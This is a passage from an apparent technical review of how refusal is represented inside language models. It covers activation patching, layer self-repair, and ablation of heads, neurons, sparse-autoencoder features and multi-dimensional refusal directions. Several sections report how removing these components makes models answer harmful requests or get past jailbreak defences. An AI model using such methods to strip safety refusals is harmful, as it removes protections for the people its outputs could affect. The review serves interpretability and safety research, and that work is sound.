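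Role-play prompts provide related evidence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that 38.0 percent of role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba still succeeded when only refusal was strengthened, and 17.5 percent succeeded when a persona direction was also removed. Falcon-Mamba is not a transformer, and the combination worked less well on Mistral 7B, which is one.

### Activation patching

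Researchers can also apply activation patching, the technique from the 2023 search for a refusal circuit, one layer at a time by copying activations between a run on a harmful prompt and a run on a harmless one. Copying from the harmful run to the harmless run tests whether the harmful run's activations at that layer are enough to cause refusal, and copying in the other direction tests whether refusal depends on them.

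Directional ablation leaves a projection of 0, which may be unusual for the model. Patching avoids this by copying in a value the model produced in another run. The researcher must copy only part of the residual stream, because copying all of it at every token position makes the rest of the run identical to the run that supplied the values, whichever layer the researcher picks. Researchers usually copy one token position, the output of one layer, or the component along one direction.

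A patching sweep can still mislead in the same way as an ablation sweep. In the three-layer model, if every layer writes 0 on harmless requests, copying one layer's output from the harmful run gives a final projection of 2. This is too low for refusal, so no layer appears sufficient. Copying the stream's projection instead gives 2 after layer 1, 4 after layer 2 and 6 after layer 3. The model refuses in the last two cases, so the late layers again appear responsible.

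*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports a sweep of all 64 layers of an open model. The intervention had little effect up to layer 24 and a large, steady effect from about layer 51. At the last layer, it completely reproduced the other run's first-token scores. That result is trivial, because the residual stream there directly determines the next token.

Foo and Lee combined ablation and patching in one test. They recorded each prompt's projection at layer 16, removed the direction, and added the recorded amount back at every token position. This restored 95 percent of the lost margin on average, while doing the same with a random direction restored nothing. The result helps rule out general damage as the cause of the drop, since adding back a single number per prompt would not repair such damage.

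### Self-repair

In the examples so far, each layer writes the same amount whatever happens to the others. Layers in a real model read the stream before they write to it, so removing one layer's output can change what later layers write.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much this matters for factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a person plays. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with values from other prompts, and compared the direct and total effects on the correct token's score. The direct effect is the change in score when the outputs of all other layers stay fixed, and the total effect is the change when later layers can change in response.

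McGrath and colleagues found that for most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also harm the layers that rely on it. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Certain late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

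In the three-layer example, suppose layer 3 makes up for 70 percent of whatever layer 2 fails to write. Zeroing layer 2 has a direct effect of −2, and layer 3 then writes an extra 1.4:

total effect = −2 + 1.4 = −0.6

The final projection is 5.4 instead of 4, so a component sweep would make layer 2 look less than a third as important as it is in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a small ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant, and add that the network may compensate best for the loss of its more important components.

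It is unclear why a network would learn this. This model learned it without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it favors networks with backups.

Layers also oppose each other without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers' contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but contributions from layers further apart did not. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, which includes the depths where many refusal directions come from. It was absent from GPT-2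 and Microsoft's Phi models.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution up or down before it reached the second layer. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more. Deleting it reduced the opposition, and in some cases the second layer even wrote in the direction of the missing contribution. This last result resembles self-repair, but they caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally enters.

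This kind of correction also distorts a component sweep. Suppose layer 1 writes 2, layer 2 writes 3, and layer 3 writes 2 of its own but subtracts 1 in response to layer 2. The total is again 6. Zeroing layer 2 removes both its 3 and the correction, so the projection falls by only 2, to 4. Part of what a layer writes may have no lasting effect because the next layer cancels it.

The second layer cancelled roughly all of any change in the directions it corrected most strongly, but amplified changes in others by about half. Adding a refusal direction at one layer could therefore work badly because the next layer cancels it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such cancellation is one reason steering often needs very large vectors, but they did not test this, and neither of these two studies measured refusal.

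### Localisation and editing

Researchers look for the layer responsible for a behaviour either to understand the model or to decide where to change it. The second use assumes that interventions work best in the layer responsible. Research on factual knowledge gave early reason to doubt this assumption. Earlier studies had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, and had then edited the weights in those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing results predicted where edits would succeed and found almost no relationship. Edits often worked well in layers that tracing had not picked out.

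An edit must be made where it can alter the output, but the refusal signal need not originate there. Suppose layer 1 of the three-layer model writes the whole refusal signal of +6 and the other layers write nothing. Patching would correctly trace the signal to layer 1, but a researcher could stop the refusal just as well by changing layer 3's weights to write −6, cancelling the signal.

Later work on refusal has found the same gap in several ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, a broader ablation worked just as well without the layer that had the largest effect in the sweep. In Qwen2.5-Omni, layer 8 separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, but intervening there was nearly useless. Foo and Lee claim only to have found where the refusal margin depends on a direction, and say explicitly that this does not locate where the model computes refusal. Zhong and Li go further and claim that the persona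 exerts its influence after the model computes refusal. Their sweep supports this less well, because they chose the layer where the persona entered.

The safest way to change a model, for example to reduce over-refusal, is to try the actual change at several depths and compare the replies. Miao and colleagues did this on a small scale with their correction for emotional prompts.

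## Ablating attention heads, neurons and learned features

A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains 32 attention heads and more than 14,000 MLP neurons, and most of them probably have little to do with refusal. Researchers therefore also ablate these smaller parts. Testing the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so they often first estimate how much each part writes along the refusal direction.

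### Direct attribution

The residual stream is a sum, and the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. For the stream x at a given layer and token position,

r·x = r·(embedding) + sum of r·(output of c) over all earlier components c

Direct attribution gives each component its own term in this sum, and it also works for single neurons. Each neuron writes a fixed vector w scaled by its activation a, so it contributes a(r·w). The calculation needs only cached activations. Researchers usually compare the average contribution on refused prompts with the average on answered ones.

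A component can contribute heavily along r without being necessary for refusal. If heads A and B each write enough along r to cause a refusal, the model still refuses when only one of them is removed. Later components may also make up for a missing contribution. Or a head may write along r only after the last layer that uses the signal.

A component can also be essential without contributing directly. Suppose A and B both respond to an earlier head, C, which detects harm and writes along some other direction. Direct attribution gives C a score of 0, but removing C reduces the contributions of A and B to 0, and the refusal disappears. Attribution can therefore help researchers choose which components to test, but it can't replace ablation.

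### Heads and MLPs in two kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests when they lack the information to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these knowledge refusals with safety refusals using 213 groups of four matched prompts. In one group, the user asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel (a knowledge refusal) or of a resident in the user's building (a safety refusal). The two answerable prompts ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

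The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the activations for the answerable versions of prompts from those for the refusal versions. They used three chat models, along with copies they had further trained on both kinds of refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

The study also reports that each of the two directions, scaled to length one, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. This component is always √((1 + c)/2), where c is their cosine similarity, so it adds no information beyond c. It would be 0.71 even if the directions were perpendicular. The two kinds of refusal overlap substantially but are far from identical.

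Probes trained on safety refusals also separated knowledge refusals from their answerable versions, with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. Another possible reason is that the knowledge prompts contain invented names and their answerable versions contain well-known ones. A probe trained on them could learn to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help it with safety prompts.

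The researchers used direct attribution to find the components involved, then ablated the highest-scoring heads. In all three further-trained models, removing the top five heads for the shared direction lowered the projection onto that direction more than removing random heads did. These heads were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but between 12 and 60 percent of the way through Gemma.

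They also ablated the top ten heads for the part of the direction specific to knowledge refusals. This lowered the projection more on knowledge prompts than on safety prompts in Llama and Qwen, but raised the projection on safety prompts in Gemma. Zeroing one MLP at a time gave a similar result. The difference between knowledge and safety prompts was largest in the last tenth of the layers, and the pattern was weaker in Gemma.

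The researchers measured how these ablations changed the projection, not the number of refusals. They had chosen these heads for writing along the direction, so removing them should lower the projection unless other components compensate. Random heads write little along it, so they are a weak baseline. The experiment supports the attribution scores, but it doesn't show that the model needs these heads to refuse.

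The late components may mainly affect the reason the model gives for refusing. When the researchers converted the final-layer directions into vocabulary scores, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated "presently", on the knowledge side, from "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side. They propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The vocabulary scores fit this account, but the last-layer activations would have to differ before two different explanations even if the account were wrong.

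### Estimating a direction from one component

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from the residual stream, but they can also use the difference in means of a single component's output, before the network adds it to the stream. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compares the two methods in a defence against jailbreaks. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, the system added a refusal direction to the activations throughout the reply.

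The defence cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98 to 14 percent in Mistral 7B and from 25 to 0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B when it used a direction from the attention output. Directions from the residual stream did much worse in the main comparisons, but the difference could have been due to the strength of the push. In Mistral, a typical residual stream vector is about 28 times as long as a typical attention output, so a push of the same relative size is about 28 times as large in the residual stream.

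The researchers therefore repeated the test with pushes of the same absolute size. They included Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, so they used the output of each layer's main block instead. Without the defence, attacks on both models succeeded about 98 percent of the time.

| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component output | Component output | 6% | 15% |
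| Component output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

At this strength, the effect depended heavily on where the researchers had estimated the direction and little on where they added it. Falcon-Mamba reached 100 percent because its replies had degenerated into repetitive text, which Llama Guard labelled unsafe, so the figure does not mean that the model answered every harmful request. The contrast is less clear in Mistral, the transformer, where the stream direction still halved the attack success rate.

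A direction from the stream can also work if it is added at low strength. In a test of 40 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, this cut attack success from 27.5 to 7.5 percent and left every reply coherent. At twice that strength, only 72.5 percent of replies were coherent, and Llama Guard labelled all of them unsafe. The stream direction therefore seems to work over a narrower range of strengths, rather than not at all. This fits the success of Arditi and colleagues, who added a stream direction at its natural length and tested it on ordinary harmless requests.

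The range is probably narrower because the stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so a difference in means there picks up more than refusal. In the two transformers, the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to a role-play persona direction at the attention output. In the stream, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.52 to 0.76, so pushing towards refusal also pushed towards the persona. Directions from MLP outputs worked about as well as those from attention outputs, so the result does not depend on attention.

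As a defence, the method only matched a simple rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. The researchers measured it on 64-token replies. When they let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, attack success rose from 5 to 17.5 percent and only 10.5 percent of the replies were coherent. None of the strengths they tried gave long replies that were both coherent and safe.

### Ablating 0.1 percent of neurons

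Neurons are much smaller units than heads. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* reports the effect of zeroing the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, that is about 2,300 of the 2.3 million neurons. The researchers measured refusal rates on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
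|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% |

The paper claims that the ablation cut refusals by more than half in every model, but they fell by only 44 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 36 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. Model size doesn't explain the weak result for Qwen2.5-3B, since the ablation worked far better on both the 1.5B and 7B versions.

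The baselines are also inconsistent. In a second experiment on the same benchmark, the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refused 43.4 percent of requests instead of 90 percent. The researchers attribute such differences to having used fewer prompts to choose the neurons. But the choice of neurons can't affect an unmodified model, so something else about the measurement must have changed.

#### The gap between refusals and harmful answers

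The refusal rate fell by an average of 54 percentage points for the Llama models and 67 for the Qwen models. StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of only 6 percent and 31 percent, respectively. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are relative increases or absolute increases of 0.06 and 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. The effect is larger if they are absolute, because no score can exceed 1.

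Even on that reading, the gap is large. If all of the increase came from requests that the models had stopped refusing, the average score of those replies would have risen by about

0.06 / 0.54 = 0.11 for Llama

0.31 / 0.67 = 0.46 for Qwen

A detailed and convincing harmful answer scores 1. In most cases where Llama stopped refusing, it therefore did not give a useful harmful answer, while the Qwen models seem to have moved further towards real compliance.

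The study's other measures could easily miss this. It counted refusals by keyword search, and its "quality" score measured only how little a reply repeated itself, so a vague or evasive reply would pass both tests. Ablation changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by no more than one point, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the weak answers.

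Many of these neurons may help produce the wording of a refusal. Among the top 200 neurons, 87 percent in Llama-3.2-1B were in the last three of 16 layers, and 95 percent in Qwen2.5-3B were in the last quarter of layers. Arditi and colleagues had left the last layers out of their search to avoid picking up mere wording.

However, neurons selected in the same way for naming capital cities or matching verbs to subjects were just as concentrated in the late layers, so the late position is not specific to refusal. The selection method may favour late layers whatever the task.

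#### Comparison with base models

The researchers ran the same experiment on the base versions of these models. The selected neurons were again mostly in late layers, but zeroing them changed the content of the text more than it changed refusals. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning turned an existing structure into a "gate" for refusal.

The evidence for this is limited. Most of the base models refused no more than about 20 percent of requests to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-72B, the highest among them, did fall from 35.4 to 21.2 percent. The base and chat versions also shared few of their top 200 neurons (17 for Llama-3.2-1B and 28 for Qwen2.5-3B), although the neurons were distributed similarly across layers.

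### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it as the reason for studying learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the few that remain:

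h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learned in training. To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its term and leave the rest of h unchanged, including the part the autoencoder did not reconstruct. If the feature is inactive, its term is zero, so ablating it has no effect.

A feature can control how a reply starts without controlling whether it becomes a refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that small models couldn't answer correctly. In Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening one feature made the opening of a refusal the most likely next token for all 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. But when Kazei steered the model along refusal directions and let it continue, only about a third of the replies became complete refusals. The rest returned to answering the question.

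Kazei got the same rate by forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, so the intervention had no more effect in this model than the opening words alone. In Gemma 2 2B, however, a strong intervention produced complete refusals 87 percent of the time.

Pushing Qwen the other way mostly turned refusals into confident wrong answers, as the model still lacked the facts it needed. Similarly, an intervention in the neuron study removed many refusals without producing equally useful answers.

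### Backup features

The clearest evidence of redundancy among learned features comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2025; AAAI 2026), which searched for sets of features whose removal made Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. According to HarmBench's classifier, the ablations succeeded on 33 percent of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70 percent in Llama.

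In Llama, 77 of the 110 features that seemed to matter had been inactive on the prompts in question, as had 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, so the researchers left these features out and repeated the experiment. The number of successful ablations fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

Their explanation is that some features become active only after the ablation removes others. Suppose feature A writes 4 along the refusal direction, and feature B writes 4 only when A is missing. The model refuses if the total is above 3.

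| Features ablated | A writes | B writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | refuses |
| A | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| B | 4 | 0 | refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | complies |

Ablating features A and B one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Direct attribution on the unmodified model would identify A but give B a score of 0.

Prakash and colleagues confirmed that ablating the active features switched on backup features. In Llama, 74 percent of the backup features became active on the template's special tokens, and about 97 percent of those did so on the first token of the text. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at the first token contains no information about the harmful request that follows, and the ablation itself must have changed that vector.

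These features could still influence refusal, because every later token can attend to the first one. But the Llama result may partly reflect a general disturbance rather than a specialised backup for refusal. Gemma provides better evidence of such a backup, since its backup features became active on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers strengthened these features on the first token, Gemma described meditation as harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss meditation at all, whereas Llama only produced stray repetitions of "no".

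As a control, the researchers ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This never made Llama comply and made Gemma comply on only 5 prompts, so the effect clearly depended on which features were ablated. A useful further control would replace the inactive features in each set with random inactive ones to test whether the particular backups matter.

The features are hard to interpret. Automatic descriptions linked some to harm and violence, but most to programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features. The exact counts of backup features therefore depend on the autoencoders as well as the language models.

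### Whether refusal can be both concentrated and redundant

The neuron study suggests that refusal depends on a tiny part of the network, while the feature study suggests that it has many backups. Both can be true if the backups are inside that tiny part. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, 10 of them each write 1 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total is above 3. Removing any one of the 10 leaves a total of 9, so the model still refuses. Removing all 10, which are 0.1 percent of the neurons, leaves 0, so it stops refusing.

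Depth could also explain why the two results differ. Several earlier routes might feed the same late neurons. Blocking one route would then leave the others working, while removing the late neurons would affect them all. If most of the selected neurons are close to the output, few layers remain that could compensate for their removal. The failed ablation of six heads in Llama 2 7B is consistent with this explanation.

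In Llama, Prakash and colleagues found a second set of features affecting refusal, whose removal alone worked on 330 of 372 prompts. Removing it switched off some of the first set and cut the activity of the rest by 81 percent on average, so the first set seems to depend on the second rather than being backed up by it. In Gemma, removing the second set alone worked on only 8 prompts and barely changed the first.

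The case for a small late bottleneck is incomplete. Qwen2.5-3B still refused more than half of the requests after the neuron ablation, and the low rubric scores for Llama suggest that much of the effect was on wording. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, so researchers could test the idea directly by ablating its late neurons, checking whether any inactive features become active, and judging the content of the replies.

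## Whether refusal has more than one direction

Removing one direction can stop most refusals, but this does not prove that only that direction would work. Arditi and colleagues give the simplest account, in which refusal depends on a single number, the projection r·x. Later researchers have proposed a line with an offset, a subspace of several dimensions, and a cone of directions.

### A line with an offset

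Directional ablation treats a projection of 0 as the absence of a refusal signal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that activations often lie far from zero and that most behaviours have a typical level other than "none". They measure the signal from a reference point v₀ instead. For a direction r of length one,

a = r·(x − v₀) = r·x − r·v₀

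The constant term makes a an affine function of x rather than a linear one. Marshall and colleagues use the harmless mean as v₀. Their ablation deletes a vector's own projection and puts the reference point's projection in its place:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·v₀)

In the earlier three-number example, ordinary ablation turns the harmful mean (5, 1, 5) into (0.8, 1, −0.6). The harmless mean (2, 1, 1) has a projection of 2, so the corrected version adds back (1.2, 0, 1.6), which gives the harmless mean. Adding the full difference in means, (3, 0, 4), after this correction moves any prompt to the harmful level.

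Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models, intervening at one layer near the middle of each. Plain activation addition leaves a harmful prompt with a stronger refusal signal than a harmless one. The corrected method gives both prompts the same signal strength, and in Llama 3 8B it brought their refusal rates closer together. The rates were nearly equal only when the researchers went half a step beyond each mean, so the projection probably doesn't capture everything that affects refusal.

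The offset made the most difference in a single model that is not a transformer, the recurrent network Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Ordinary ablation made it write gibberish, while ablation with the offset gave coherent text. In the affine account, refusal is still one-dimensional, because the offset changes the zero point but not the number of directions.

### Subspaces

A subspace contains every weighted combination of a set of directions. If v₁ to v_k are perpendicular and have length one, ablating the subspace removes all k projections:

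x' = x − v₁(v₁·x) − … − v_k(v_k·x)

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably induces and suppresses it, with little gain from adding more. The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted only coherent replies as successes. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Five directions did not reliably control refusals unrelated to harm, in which an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion.

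The two tests differ in both the kind of refusal and the method for finding directions. The safety directions came from harmful and harmless prompts, while the general ones came from refusing and agreeing replies to the same harmless question. The second method may simply find worse directions. In Qwen, removing three or five directions also made replies less coherent, which lowers the score regardless of how much of the refusal signal is gone.

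*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that over-refusals need more principal components than harmful refusals to explain 80 percent of the variance in their activations. This is weaker evidence for a subspace, because the variance also reflects differences in topic and wording that may have no effect on refusal.

The number of directions may also depend on the model. One researcher compared seven small chat models, using 1,000 pairs of harmful and safe prompts on similar subjects. A language model scored how far each ablated model complied with harmful requests.

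| Model | Best compliance score with one direction removed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen-1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | about 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 15% |

In Qwen-1.8B, the directions from the later layers were nearly parallel. In Llama-3.2-1B, only neighbouring layers had similar directions, and removing the directions from four layers together raised the score from 21 to 36 percent. The researcher concluded that refusal occupies a low-dimensional subspace in that model. The increase fits this idea, but the model still refused most requests, so those four directions can't be the whole subspace. A single badly estimated direction would also give a low score.

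Another measure gives a different ranking of model families. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) isolated the change in activations that alignment training causes on safety prompts beyond the change it causes on control prompts. The main direction of this change had an average cosine similarity to the difference-in-means direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen models fit a single direction best in the small-model comparison and worst here, so neither result supports a general rule about families.

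Training data may help explain why safety refusals need so few dimensions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) calculated how training on refusals would push a model's activations. Most of the pushes lay along one axis, which had an average similarity of 0.56 to the refusal direction across seven datasets. If nearly all the refusals in the training data use the same few words, the model might need to learn only one direction.

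### Cones

A subspace that contains r also contains −r, but adding −r should make refusal less likely. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for cones, which allow only non-negative weights:

cone = all vectors λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The b vectors are perpendicular and have length one. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It includes b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂.

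For every direction in a refusal cone, adding more of it must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues started with random vectors and used gradient descent to adjust them until they met both conditions.

Even a single direction found this way had fewer side effects than a difference in means. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the unmodified Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8. Ablating the difference in means lowered the score to 47.8, and ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4.

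The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They drew 256 directions from each cone and measured the attack success rate of each. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

A single underlying signal could produce some of this pattern. Suppose refusal depends only on a direction d halfway between b₁ and b₂, and the model refuses if the projection onto d is above 4. Both b₁ and b₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to d, so ablating either one removes half of the signal. A projection of 7 falls to 3.5, and the model complies. Ablating any direction between b₁ and b₂ would also make the model comply, although there is only one signal.

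This explanation is less convincing for larger cones. If d were equally close to five perpendicular directions, ablating one of them would remove only a fifth of the signal. The explanation does predict that directions at the edge of a cone fail first, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Ablating a direction v does not immediately change the projection onto a perpendicular direction r:

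r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

Later layers can still make the projection onto r depend on the projection onto v. Suppose the residual stream's projection is 4 onto v and 0 onto r, and the next MLP reads the projection onto v and writes the same amount along r. Both projections are then 4. If a researcher ablates v before the MLP runs, the MLP writes nothing, and both projections are 0.

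Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction when they found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

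Here, "x with μ ablated" is the activation in a run where the researcher also removed μ from all earlier layers, so the condition covers indirect effects.

The researchers found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, both with the difference-in-means direction and with one another. Each new direction was generally weaker than the last, but all worked better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, which exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction once four were ablated. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers gave no such improvement.

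Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised text to append to harmful prompts, aiming both to weaken one of these directions and to elicit an answer. The text weakened the direction, and the model complied 36 percent of the time. The direction is therefore not just an artefact of editing activations. However, because the text was also optimised to elicit an answer, it is hard to say how much of the compliance came from weakening the direction.

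The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The combined ablations support this, but the independence condition covers only the directions they compared. Two independent directions could both contribute to a third, and ablating either one would then weaken the third without affecting the other. They also enforced independence only at the last token position, and they acknowledge that using the same target replies for every direction may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

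### Counting directions by erasing them

Researchers can use iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to look for several directions. They train a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, remove the classifier's direction by directional ablation, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat.

In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) test whether INLP, which uses several directions, can steer refusal as well as the single difference-in-means direction. They compare the two methods on five open chat models, using two INLP interventions. Nullspace projection deletes the directions that the classifiers found, while counterfactual flipping moves activations to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries.

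The number of rounds needed is not a reliable count of dimensions. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) includes an artificial dataset with 1,024 coordinates in which only the sign of the first determines the label, so one direction contains all the relevant information. But a difference in means estimated from 10,000 samples has small errors in the other 1,023 coordinates, which together lower its similarity to the true direction to about 0.93. Removing the estimated direction leaves about 14 percent of the true difference between the groups. A second classifier could find this remainder, and INLP would then count two directions instead of one.

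Different methods can also give different directions for the same data. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei compared a difference in means with a probe's direction at the same layer, using the same groups of refused and wrongly answered questions. The two directions had a similarity of only 0.46. The probe gives less weight to directions that vary widely within each group, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. Finding two directions therefore does not establish that there are two mechanisms.

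### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, first released in February 2026, computes a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some are safety refusals, such as refusing hate speech or help with crime. Others concern incomplete questions, tasks the model can't do, or requests that treat it as a person. One category covers over-refusals. Each direction came from 32 harmless prompts and 32 that called for a refusal or, in the case of over-refusals, wrongly received one.

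In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions grouped together, as did those for incomplete or impossible requests. Differences in topic could explain part of the distance between directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used matched prompts, and the directions for its two kinds of refusal were closer together, at least at the layer where they were most similar.

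The researchers then added each direction to the activations on 200 test prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unmodified models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. The ranges below cover all 11 directions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

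The lowest figures for Llama and Qwen come from the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect in Qwen. The other directions made all three models refuse nearly everything. The researchers describe this as a single control knob. The directions are hard to distinguish at such high strengths, but adding them more weakly produced a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The directions mainly changed how the models refused. For example, directions for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while safety directions made it mention harm or illegality.

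Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. The next table gives the percentage of refused harmful prompts that the models stopped refusing after ablation, for selected directions.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
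| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The paper's text describes a much stronger effect for the general safety direction. It reports that ablating this direction made safety refusals collapse, while the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the non-safety requests. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8 to 14.1 percent in the table. Both the text and the table suggest that removing one category's direction leaves other refusal signals in place. But the mixture is also a single direction, and removing it stopped most refusals.

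Simple geometry could explain why addition looks uniform and ablation does not. Suppose each category's direction has a similarity of 0.71 to a shared direction d, and the rest of it is unrelated to the other categories' directions. Any two category directions then have a similarity of 0.5, about the level in Gemma. Adding any of them pushes the activations along d, and a larger addition makes up for the imperfect match. Ablating a single category direction removes only half of the signal along d, and ablation can't be strengthened to make up for this. Averaging all 11 directions cancels most of the unrelated parts, so ablating the average leaves only about 8 percent of the signal.

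Results from sparse autoencoders in Gemma and Llama were similar. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few.

### Two components in Gemma 2 9B

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. At layer 20 of 42, the directions separating these two groups from neutral questions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with each other. The harmful-request direction had a similarity of 0.68 with the usual difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts, and the other had a similarity of 0.24.

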